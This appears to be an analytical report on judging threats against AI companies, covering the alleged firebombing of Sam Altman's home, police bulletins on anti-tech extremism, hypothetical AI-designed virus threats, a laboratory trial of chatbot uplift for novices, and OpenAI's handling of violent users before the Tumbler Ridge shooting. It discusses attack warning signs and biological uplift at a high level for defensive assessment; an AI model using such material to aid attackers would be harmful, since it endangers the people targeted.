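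These are allegations, and he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

He allegedly made a direct threat at the headquarters, but this was some 83 minutes after the attack on Altman's home. Villalobos mentions no earlier threat to Altman or the company. This fits Fein and Vossekuil's finding, although she included only the facts she thought necessary for an arrest warrant, so she may have left out an earlier threat.

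But he had told other people. In a statement quoted by Fortune, Stop AI said that he had joined its public online forum several months earlier, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After a firm "yes", he stopped posting. Reporters working on a podcast about AI had noticed the question, and one of them asked him privately what he meant. According to Longview Investigations, he replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", apparently a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a health-insurance executive in 2024. The reporters interviewed him remotely in late January and published an edited version of the interview after the attack.

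Police later looked into his stay in San Francisco. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he checked into a hotel on 6 April and that a young woman called the hotel two days later to ask for a late checkout for him. Police thought she might have been a co-conspirator. That is possible, but a friend who knew nothing about an attack could have made the same call.

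| Sign | What somebody knew before 10 April | What came out afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | He strongly opposed advanced AI | He had apparently written about AI causing human extinction |
| Research on the target | Nothing made public | He was carrying what looked like the names and addresses of AI executives and investors |
| Preparation | The hotel knew he was staying there, but not why | Police found incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter |
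| Leakage | He asked about violence on the forum, wrote of "Luigi-ing" chief executives and gave an interview | He emailed a version of his document to people at his former college on the day of the attack |
| Last-resort outlook | Reporters thought he believed the time had come for violence | He had apparently written that he must "lead by example" |
| Sudden change | He stopped posting on the forum | His lawyer said he had been acutely psychotic |

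The middle column shows a grievance and an interest in violence, the first two steps on Weston and Calhoun's path. All the clear evidence of research and preparation is in the right-hand column. His messages in January would have given an assessor good reason to find out more, because he had named a type of target and repeated his interest in violence when a reporter asked. But he hadn't named Altman, a place or a date, and other people make tasteless jokes about Mangione. A fair assessment then would have been that he was much more likely than the average critic of AI to attack someone, but still unlikely to, though further inquiries might have changed that assessment.

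Even the middle column may reflect some hindsight. In The Free Press, the interviewer recalls that Moreno-Gama's posts suggested he thought it was time to use violence, but the interviewer wrote this after the arrest, when the posts would have looked more sinister. The Free Press and Longview describe the work of the same reporters, so they count as one source. Stop AI's statement independently confirms the question about violence, but the group had reason to stress how firmly it had answered. The original posts and the full recording of the interview would be better evidence.

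Other details seem like warnings only in hindsight. Garry's List points out that four months before the attack Moreno-Gama had recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, but people who would never hurt anyone also recommended it.

A protest group can hardly let people discuss violence on its forum, but Stop AI's ban may have had an unwanted effect. It seems to have ended Moreno-Gama's posts without ending his interest in the subject. The clearest warning came when a reporter asked him what he meant.

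His email to his former college is an example of what threat assessors call *final act behaviour*, the last preparations before an attack, such as sending out an explanation of it. Villalobos gives the date of the email but not the time. If he sent it before leaving for Altman's home, somebody might have raised the alarm, but probably nobody at the college would have read it in the middle of the night.

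Prosecutors first charged him in federal court with attempting to destroy property by means of explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes incendiary devices. Neither charge was for making a threat. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or to coerce officials. His lawyer's account of psychosis doesn't rule out a political aim, since someone can be seriously ill and still have one. Psychosis is also not a useful warning sign by itself, because most people who have it never attack anyone.

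Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco*. Despite the location and timing, the incident shouldn't count as an attack on Altman without evidence that the two people were aiming at him or his home, since "negligent" suggests carelessness.

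### Police bulletins on "anti-tech extremism"

In 2026 journalists obtained several bulletins in which American police and intelligence offices warned one another about violence against AI companies and data centres. Some came from fusion centers, offices where local, state and federal agencies share information. Wired reported on bulletins from New York and western Pennsylvania, and Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes from them. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) describes the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center's warning of December 2025, which was made with "medium confidence" and no specific information about plans.

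If attackers seldom warn their targets but often tell others, as the research suggests, police have good reason to look for early signs, because they will usually be too late if they wait for a direct threat. Some of what the Philadelphia analysts found also deserved attention. Commenters on a Facebook meme about sabotaging AI data centres had discussed a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". Other people online had discussed methods of attack, including hoax calls, arson and nuclear material. A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said that such assessments help agencies understand new dangers and are not meant to portray lawful speech as criminal.

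Critics object to what the analysts counted as a sign of danger. The analysts' indicators of an increased threat included minor vandalism, but also "disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls for boycotts and protests, and extensive criticism of higher electricity bills. The First Amendment to the US constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that these were legitimate political concerns and that he hoped police scrutiny would not discourage people from raising them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the police department had been monitoring social media activity that criticised AI data centres.

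Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, raised a related objection, telling Wired that reports of suspicious activity are often about vague or innocent behaviour and let officers see what they want to see. Fusion centers had earlier warned about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security department paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

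Protest is a poor indicator of who will carry out an attack, even if the only goal is to prevent attacks. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having data centres nearby. Even if every future attacker shares this view, knowing that a person holds it multiplies the odds that he is an attacker by only about 1.4 (1 divided by 0.7). Complaints about electricity bills are unlikely to be much better indicators. Police who follow up such signs will spend nearly all their time on harmless people.

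The analysts may instead have meant that more protest in a region is a sign of more anger there, and that one or two violent people might emerge from it even if hardly any of the protesters are dangerous. That is plausible, but protest could also make violence less likely, because it gives people an alternative that they presumably think might work. If police attention frightens people out of protesting, a few of them may decide that peaceful methods are useless. The news reports and social media posts the analysts used can't show which effect is larger. That would take a comparison of places with more and less protest.

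The other two offices' warnings were too vague to be much use. The New York analysts wrote that over the next five years AI might fuel large protests that turned into unrest and extremist violence. Almost nothing could prove that wrong. The Pennsylvania analysts warned that state-backed groups, criminals and extremists "may target" data centres. They did not say which was most likely, and an operator needs different protection against each.

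Weston and Calhoun's criteria would have excluded much of the Philadelphia material. An anonymous post on a local anti-capitalist blog, illustrated with a cartoon of an old computer full of arrows, called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI" and urged readers to attack, but named no target. The discussion of the Berwick site meets the criteria because it concerned a particular place, although the commenters may have been joking.

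Most of the early steps towards an attack are lawful, so it would be a mistake to ignore all lawful behaviour. A better test is whether the behaviour brings somebody closer to harming a particular target. Watching when the guards at a data centre change shifts may do that, while complaining about the centre's effect on electricity bills does not.

Moreno-Gama's username on the Stop AI forum was "Butlerian Jihadist". The phrase comes from the science-fiction novel *Dune*, where it refers to a past human revolt against thinking machines, and it is an obvious joke or slogan for anyone who dislikes AI. His arrest therefore does little to show that the Philadelphia bulletin's analysts were right, especially as the bulletin was about data centres near Philadelphia, not an executive's home in San Francisco. His question about violence, and his answer when a reporter followed it up, were much better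 reasons to worry about him than his username.

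## Threats to use AI to cause harm

The kerosene and incendiary devices that police say they found on Daniel Moreno-Gama are good evidence that he could start a fire. A chatbot account would be almost no evidence that someone could carry out a threat to use AI to cause harm, because hundreds of millions of people have one. Ordinary-looking questions typed into the chatbot might not be useful evidence either.

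Mentioning AI can also make a threat more frightening without making the sender more capable. A man who writes that he will use AI to poison a city's water still needs poison and a way to get it into the water. An analyst can cross out the reference to AI and see whether the remaining threat is plausible. A paper published by the Nautilus Institute warns that being too quick to call a leader's words a nuclear threat can inflate fear and weaken a country's resolve to defend itself. Officials who talk about an "AI weapon" before anyone has examined the claim may do the same.

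### The test for nuclear extortion letters

In 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windscreen, typed in red, from someone who claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the city and wanted money and safe passage out of the country. The science was garbled, but a second, handwritten note included a return address and a drawing of the bomb that an expert considered roughly accurate. The house at that address was abandoned, but neighbours told police about a boy who mowed the lawn. The boy was 14, and his handwriting matched the note. Cameron Reed recounts the case in a history of the American teams that search for hidden nuclear devices.

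In May 1974 someone demanded $200,000 and threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston. Scientists rushed there to search, and the government then created a permanent search team, according to Richelson's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (2009). Sending the team to every threatened city would have been very wasteful, so officials needed a way to judge from a message how serious the threat was. The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages, October 1985* describes a project that the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded in 1977 for this purpose.

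Reed lists the three things that the assessors consider:

- *Technical feasibility* is whether the weapon in the message could work.
- *Operational practicality* is whether the sender could obtain the materials, build the weapon and get it to the target.
- *Behavioural resolve* is whether the sender seems determined to go through with it.

Feasibility and practicality are two parts of capability, and resolve is similar to intent. Two teams assess every message so they can check each other's conclusions.

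A 1979 case shows why the test has to fit the exact act threatened. An employee of a General Electric plant took some low-enriched uranium and threatened to send vials of it to newspapers and activist groups unless the company paid him. Low-enriched uranium is no use for making a bomb, but he had threatened only to mail it, which he could do because he already had it.

Richelson says the search team evaluated more than 100 nuclear extortion threats and incidents between 1974 and 1996, and only a dozen required it to deploy. Reed reports about 350 threats since 1970, including threats to attack reactors, and says virtually all were hoaxes.

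This record suggests the assessors prevented many unnecessary searches. It doesn't show how well they would recognise a real nuclear bomb, because they have had almost none to assess. It also doesn't prove that the next threat will be a hoax. If 1 nuclear threat in 117 were real, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 350 hoaxes in a row.

### An invented message about an AI-designed virus

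Suppose a city council receives this message: "An AI has designed a virus for me that no vaccine can stop. I will release it on Friday unless you cancel the data centre." The sender gives no technical details. According to Allen and Buckley's *Nuclear and Radiological Threats*, the programme that uses the three-part test also assesses some chemical and biological threats, so the test is a reasonable place to start.

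| Part of the test | What the message shows | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Nothing, because it names no virus or method | AI might supply knowledge the sender lacks, or help a hoaxer sound like a scientist |
| Operational practicality | Nothing about a laboratory, materials or a means of release | AI might give advice and help to correct mistakes, but the sender would still need equipment and practice |
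| Behavioural resolve | A demand and a deadline, which a hoaxer could also write | AI might write the message and hide the sender's own style |

AI probably makes the biggest difference to technical feasibility, but an attacker needs more than a design. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors, treats acquiring, processing and spreading a chemical or biological agent as separate difficulties. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had a lot of money and scientific expertise but failed to cause mass casualties with either kind of weapon, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce such dangers. However, the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed people, so an attack can be deadly even if it falls far short of what the attackers intended.

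As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the virus design would work, a 1 per cent chance that the sender could make and release the virus if it did, and a 20 per cent chance that he would if he could. The threat then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real (0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2). A better AI system that raised the chance of a working design to 50 per cent would increase this to 1 in 1,000. Even a design that was certain to work would raise it only to 1 in 500, because making and releasing the virus would still be so difficult. An AI system that also helped with the laboratory work would raise the chance that the sender could make and release it.

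AI also weakens some of the clues that assessors have relied on. Suppose accurate science used to appear in 50 per cent of serious messages and 2 per cent of hoaxes, making it 25 times as common in serious ones. If chatbots raise those figures to 80 and 40 per cent, it becomes only twice as common. A lack of accurate science, as in the message to the council, becomes slightly better evidence of a hoax, because it goes from being about twice as common in hoaxes (98 per cent against 50) to three times as common (60 against 20).

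Clues from a sender's style may also be less useful. In the General Electric case, Murray Miron, an expert on the psychology of language, analysed the extortion letter for the search team. If a chatbot had written it, he would have been studying mostly the chatbot's style. The demand would still be informative, and so would the sender's replies if police could get him to respond.

An assessor who concludes that the virus is imaginary should still find out who sent the message, because the sender may have a more ordinary weapon. In August 1980, a very sophisticated bomb made with 1,000 pounds of dynamite was found in a casino at Lake Tahoe, Nevada. It exploded when a bomb squad tried to disarm it, but nobody was hurt. The nuclear search team then began responding to sophisticated conventional bombs as well.

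News coverage of AI-designed weapons would probably encourage more threats like this one. In *Bioterrorism*, his testimony to the US Senate, FBI counterterrorism official Caruso (2001) said that the FBI had opened 67 biological cases in 2001 before the attacks of 11 September. Anthrax then killed four people. Between mid-September and early November, the FBI responded to about 7,089 suspicious anthrax letters, and the public made an estimated 29,331 calls about suspicious packages.

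Caruso said that emergency crews have to treat each powder as real until scientists have tested it. The council has no powder to test, and no search of the city could rule out a virus that the sender is keeping at home, so the council has to rely much more on finding him.

### What chatbots added in a laboratory

AI companies often test their models' knowledge of biology with written questions, but someone who can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

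The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy rather than a dangerous one. They received safety training and a lesson on using chatbots, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The chatbots ran without the filters companies use to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the results.

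Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show whether chatbots helped or hindered people, because the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results suggest that the chatbots helped a little. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people had finished, they decided on this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. The chatbot group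 also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so a longer trial might have shown a clearer difference.

The chatbots were least useful for a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with chatbots asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups said YouTube helped them most, which makes sense if people learn laboratory skills best by watching demonstrations.

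The trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. These may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove one of the main problems the participants had. The result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about current models, but it is a good reason not to assume that high scores on written tests lead to success in a laboratory.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants had a laboratory and a list of materials, whereas the man threatening the council would need to find both without attracting attention. The participants also didn't have to release anything. He might have more than eight weeks, though.

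### Why an average doesn't settle one sender's case

*Uplift* is how much more someone can do with AI than without it. A government deciding how to regulate chatbots has good reason to care about average uplift, because its rules affect everyone, but an analyst assessing one threatening message needs to know what its sender can do.

Suppose 1,000 people want to make a dangerous virus. Without AI, 990 novices each have a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, and 10 trained biologists each have a 10 per cent chance, so about two people would succeed. Now suppose AI doesn't help the novices but raises each biologist's chance to 30 per cent. About four people would then succeed. The average chance would double, but that figure would be wrong for all 1,000 people, because the novices' chances would stay the same and the biologists' would triple.

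Hong and colleagues looked for signs that chatbots helped some participants more than others on the cell culture task and found none. But they recruited novices, so the trial can't show how much AI would help an experienced biologist. It also can't rule out large differences among the novices, since comparisons between small groups easily miss them.

A large uplift can still leave the danger small. If a sender had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, multiplying it by 1.4 would raise it to about 1 in 71,000. A sender may also be dangerous with no uplift. Five of the 76 people without chatbots completed the central tasks despite having very little experience, so bad advice from a chatbot would not prove a sender harmless. His training, laboratory access and purchases are much better evidence of the danger he poses.

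### Extortion that invokes AI training

Around 30 August 2025, a hacking group called LunaLock posted a message on Artists&Clients, a website where people hire artists. The group claimed to have stolen and encrypted all the site's data. Unless the owners paid, it would publish everything, including users' personal data, and "submit all artwork to AI companies to be added to training datasets", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Threaten to Submit Artists' Data to AI Models*. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the security researcher Tammy Harper thought this was the first time a ransomware group had explicitly used AI training as a threat.

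LunaLock had no track record from which to judge whether it would keep its word. Cyber Daily's *New LunaLock ransomware group emerges with unique extortion tactic* (2025) described Artists&Clients as its first and so far only victim. The message on the Artists&Clients site was decent evidence that the group had broken in, but did not prove that it had copied everything.

The group didn't explain how it would get the art to AI companies. Dataconomy reported a suggestion that the group could put the files in an open database, where companies' web-scraping programs might find them. Red Hot Cyber said the group could also upload the pictures to AI services whose rules allow training on users' content. Either would be easy for someone who had the files.

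LunaLock could carry out its threat to submit the art, but it could not ensure that any model learned from it. As with deliberately corrupted text, the AI company chooses what to keep in its training data. Even if the company used a picture, it might have little visible effect on a model trained on a huge number of others.

An artist's public portfolio may already be in several AI companies' training data, so submitting it to them again would change little. Submitting a private commission that had never appeared online could do more harm, because the artist can't easily get it removed once a company has trained a model on it.

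LunaLock probably included the threat about AI mainly to intimidate. Many artists object strongly to AI companies using their work, and LunaLock told the site's users to urge the owners to pay. Adding a sentence about AI took no extra effort, but uploading the files would also take little, so the group may not have been bluffing. The owners still had more reason to worry about the ordinary threat to publish personal data, which LunaLock could carry out without anyone else's cooperation.

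### How AI companies judge what users write

When someone tells a chatbot about a violent plan, the company running the chatbot may be the only one in a position to notice.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such conversations. Automated systems scan what users write and do. Some are classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless". Others look for known harmful files. When a system flags a conversation, a trained employee reads it in context and decides whether to dismiss it, take action or pass it on for closer review.

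OpenAI may ban a user who breaks its rules, close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Investigators review a small number of the more worrying cases and assess the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it believes there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

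Reporting someone to the police requires a different judgement from banning them. Reviewers can usually tell from the message itself whether it broke a rule, but to decide whether to call the police, they have to predict what its author will do, often without knowing whether the author owns a gun, has a history of violence or is writing fiction.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Police identified the shooter as 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed herself after the attack, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

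OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the account, and employees then reviewed it. CGTN, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that she had described violent scenarios and that employees debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio, a Canadian station, that it reported users only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that her activity had not appeared to meet this threshold.

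Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave a slightly different account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, writing that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). That wording is narrower, because someone may be at serious risk of attacking people without having written down a plan. It isn't clear which wording the reviewers used in June.

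Requiring the danger to be imminent was a problem under either wording. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew in June that it would happen the following February might not have called it imminent. Because people can take months to move from a grievance to an attack, a company that waits for imminent danger will miss some of them while there is still plenty of time to intervene.

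O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" and made its criteria more flexible. Its reviewers now recognise that users may be dangerous even if they don't mention a target, a weapon and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would report the account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

If OpenAI loosened its criteria several months before the letter, it did so before the shooting. If it had then reviewed the users it had already banned for violent content, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. But O'Leary also credited the company's "continued learnings", which may include lessons from the attack, and it is much easier to see an account as dangerous after its owner has killed eight people.

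After police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. The company shared the account with police and promised to improve the system. A ban may stop someone from getting a chatbot's help for a while, but it can also end the conversations that would have shown whether the danger was growing. Stop AI may have had the same problem with Moreno-Gama.

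OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to review the thresholds its automated systems use. Canadian ministers had called a meeting with the company two days before the letter "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI's April description of its procedures still required an imminent and credible risk. The main change was how much evidence a reviewer needed to conclude that such a risk existed.

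Nobody can tell from these statements whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. That depends on what she had written, what the police already knew about her, and what they could legally have done about an 18-year-old who had described violence to a chatbot but had not hurt anyone.

### Missed warnings and false reports

A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more future attackers, but it would also mean reporting many more people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users, and 300 of them will describe violence to it and later commit a serious attack. Automated systems flag 270 of these 300 people (90 per cent) and about 300,000 of the other users (0.1 per cent). Under a higher threshold, reviewers report half of the 270, or 135 people, and 0.5 per cent of the 300,000, or about 1,500. Under a lower threshold, they report 80 per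 cent of the 270, or 216 people, and 3 per cent of the 300,000, or about 9,000.

| Threshold | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports about future attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 135 | 1,500 | 8.3% |
| Flexible | 216 | 9,000 | 2.3% |

Using the flexible threshold catches 81 more attackers but also means reporting 7,500 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 93 for each extra attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do. Many people would accept it if an officer visited and asked a few questions, but far fewer would if armed police broke down the door.

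In the invented example, most of the loss of privacy also happens before anyone calls the police, because employees read conversations from about 300,000 harmless users under either threshold. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to users' information and must follow confidentiality rules. That reduces the harm, but someone who has told a chatbot about a violent fantasy or an abusive marriage may object to any stranger reading it.

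Doctors have faced a similar problem for much longer. CDC's *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook* explains that American privacy law lets them disclose medical information without consent if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat", and if the person they tell can reasonably do something about it. Public health officials worry that sharing patients' information with the police will make people less willing to confide in doctors. Similarly, if chatbot users with violent thoughts expect a company to report them, some could stop writing about those thoughts or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they write.

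A doctor can question the patient and perhaps arrange another appointment, while a reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text. Companies therefore have good reason to look for responses between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs distressed users to local crisis services, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify when the user may need support. These measures might help someone who wants help, but they are less likely to stop someone who is hiding a plan.

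An explicit threat is easier to report but isn't always more dangerous. The man near Seoul who threatened Anthropic named a target and a method, but police found no explosives at his home. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge suspect, described violent scenarios over several days, and OpenAI decided that this was not enough to alert police. Two cases can't show how often explicit threats are empty, but a company that reported only users who named a target and a method would have reported the man near Seoul and missed Van Rootselaar, the more dangerous of the two.

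O'Leary's letter includes a commitment to transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful figures would be how many people the company reports, how often the police find a weapon or a plan, and how many attackers had accounts that reviewers had dismissed. Outsiders could then replace the invented numbers in the table with real ones.

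## How assessments guide the response of states and operators

An AI company that reports violent users to the police has to accept some false reports to catch more attackers. The owner of a threatened building faces a similar tradeoff. An owner who acted only when an attack was more likely than not would ignore nearly every threat, including most of the serious ones.

### When an unlikely threat justifies action

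Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss that an attack would cause, and *e* the share of that loss the precaution would prevent. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the precaution saves *peL* on average. It is worth taking when that is more than *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose that closing part of a data centre for a week costs $2 million and would prevent half of a $200 million loss. The threshold for closing it is then a 2 / (0.5 × 200), or 2 per cent, chance that the threat is serious. The invented threat that mentioned a broken camera had a 2.4 per cent chance of being serious, so the closure would prevent $2.4 million in losses on average, slightly more than it costs. There is a 97.6 per cent chance that nothing would have happened anyway, and the owner's colleagues may well call the closure a waste, but it was still the right decision given what the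 owner knew.

Cheaper measures have lower thresholds, even if they do less. If an extra guard at the north gate costs $50,000 and prevents a tenth of the loss, the threshold is $0.05 million / (0.1 × $200 million), or 0.25 per cent. A low threshold helps when nobody knows the base rate. Under the three base rates tried earlier, the chance that this threat was serious was 0.25, 2.4 or 20 per cent. The guard roughly breaks even at the lowest figure and is clearly worth the cost at the other two, whereas the closure would be a bad mistake at the lowest.

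If there is time, investigating a threat further can be the best use of money. In the same example, the police look for signs that the sender has prepared an attack. If they find some, the chance of an attack rises to about 50 per cent, and if they don't, it falls to about 1.5 per cent, which is below the threshold for closing. An owner who waits for the result closes the site in about 2 per cent of such cases and saves an average of about $500,000 per threat compared with one who always closes it. The saving disappears if the attack comes before the police finish.

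The answer also depends on whose losses the owner counts. Amazon's credits to customers after the March attacks cost it about $150 million, according to a Forbes report cited in Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. Customers who permanently lost data suffered harm that a credit may not cover. If an attack would cost a data centre's customers another $200 million, counting their losses would lower the threshold for closing the site from 2 to 1 per cent. Counting injuries and deaths would lower it further, although people disagree about how to price them.

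A company with dozens of sites can base its response to threats on average expected losses, because its good and bad luck will tend to even out. A company with only one campus could go bankrupt before its luck evens out, so it has reason to act on less probable threats.

### False alarms and imitators

If a threat has a 2.4 per cent chance of being followed by an attack, an owner who orders a closure for every such threat will order about 41 for each attack. Those closures cost $82 million and save $100 million, so the owner comes out $18 million ahead, but 40 of them are for false alarms.

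By the tenth alarm, some staff may no longer take alarms seriously. If slow or careless responses reduce *e* from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold rises to 2.5 per cent, and closing the site for a 2.4 per cent threat is no longer worthwhile. This small drop in *e* changes the decision because the threat was only slightly above the original threshold.

A visible response can also encourage more threats. Suppose that every closure makes the news and prompts an average of 0.2 further hoaxes, and that the owner closes for each of them too. Those closures prompt more hoaxes, so one initial closure leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 closures, including itself. The total cost is then $2.5 million, and the threshold is again 2.5 per cent. If each closure prompts an average of 0.5 further hoaxes, the total cost is $4 million and the threshold is 4 per cent.

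Nobody seems to have measured whether evacuating data centres leads to more hoaxes. Threats do come in bursts. Secure Community Network (2024), which advises Jewish institutions in North America on security, recorded 83 bomb threats in 2022 and 927 in 2023, 853 of them after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October. But war in the Middle East is a more likely cause of that increase than the way buildings responded, so the figures don't show that evacuations lead to more hoaxes.

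A burst of threats should change the assessment of each one, though the direction isn't obvious. If the number of threats rises elevenfold and the number of attackers stays the same, each threat is one-eleventh as likely to be serious. But a war that inspires hoaxers may inspire attackers too. An analyst who cuts every estimate because "we are getting hundreds of these" is assuming that the number of attackers hasn't also risen.

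An owner can reduce the encouragement by responding quietly. Guards can check a loading bay without announcing why, and managers can ask some staff to work from home that day. When the city commission of Emporia, Kansas, moved its meetings online after threats, everyone could see that the threats had worked. The commission may have had no quieter option, since it has to meet in public.

### What the official guidance adds

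CISA (2025), the American agency that helps protect infrastructure, sorts bomb threats into three levels of risk. Low-risk threats are vague and indirect, medium-risk threats are direct and feasible but may not seem entirely realistic, and high-risk threats are direct, specific and realistic. The suggested responses range from continued monitoring, through lockdown and search, to evacuation. CISA's *Bomb Threats* lists other factors to consider, such as earlier threats against similar sites, how easily someone could get in, and how much time remains before the supposed attack.

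Managers with ten minutes to decide need a quick substitute for the calculation above, and these levels provide one. But the levels describe the message much better than they describe the danger. For example, the note left at Amazon's site in Manassas, Virginia, was false even though it gave a number of bombs and a deadline.

Older guidance can lead responders to underrate some threats. Guidance from the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice (DHS and DOJ 2016) treats it as a sign of low risk when someone discovers a threat, such as writing on a wall, instead of receiving it. The notes at Manassas and at Fayetteville, Georgia, might both have looked less serious under that test. The guidance also lists threats from a known caller who has called many times before as low risk. That rule is probably good on average, but a patient attacker could exploit it by first making several calls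 with empty threats.

The Secure Community Network tells its members to search the building even when the risk is low, whereas CISA allows continued monitoring instead. Much of the difference may be due to the time a search takes, which is a few minutes for a small community hall but could be hours for a data-centre campus.

CISA also reminds managers to consider the danger in the area where people will gather after an evacuation. This matters most when someone threatens a shooting, as in Fayetteville. People are safer outdoors if a gunman is inside, but safer behind locked doors if he is waiting in the car park, and the Fayetteville managers didn't know which was more likely.

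### Matching the measure to the warning time

| Time available | What an operator can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Save the message, call the police, lock doors or move people | Hardly any time to judge the threat |
| Hours | Search the site, restrict access, send staff home | Leaves the machines where they are |
| Days | Copy data elsewhere and redirect customers' traffic | Needs a fast connection and spare computers |
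| Months or years | Bury or spread out buildings, add backup cooling and air defences | The danger may change before the work is finished |

The steps in the first row take almost no effort, so they are worth taking for almost any threat. DHS and DOJ advise people to print, photograph or copy a threatening email, including its subject line, and to note when it arrived. A manager who deletes an upsetting message may destroy the best clue to who sent it.

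On 31 March, the IRGC threatened 18 companies, giving about a day's notice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens* quotes the deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April and the advice that employees leave their workplaces immediately. The IRGC also told people living within a kilometre to leave, according to Semafor's *Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats* (2026).

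A company first had to work out what kind of attack to expect. TechCentral.ie's *Iran threatens cyberattacks on 18 American tech giants* described a message telling people to leave the buildings, which would not stop a cyberattack. A manager who read only the headline might have prepared only for hacking.

Reuters (2026) reported on 7 April that Western and Saudi companies in Riyadh had extended their advice to work from home, because employees feared what Iran would do if Washington carried out its threats that week. The advice covered business districts where Microsoft and Apple, both on the IRGC's list, have offices. A ceasefire followed within two days, but the firms were right to be careful. Iran had been firing at its neighbours for more than five weeks, debris had just fallen on Oracle's building in Dubai, and most office workers can work from home for a few days. The same advice would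 have disrupted a data centre much more, because it needs technicians on site.

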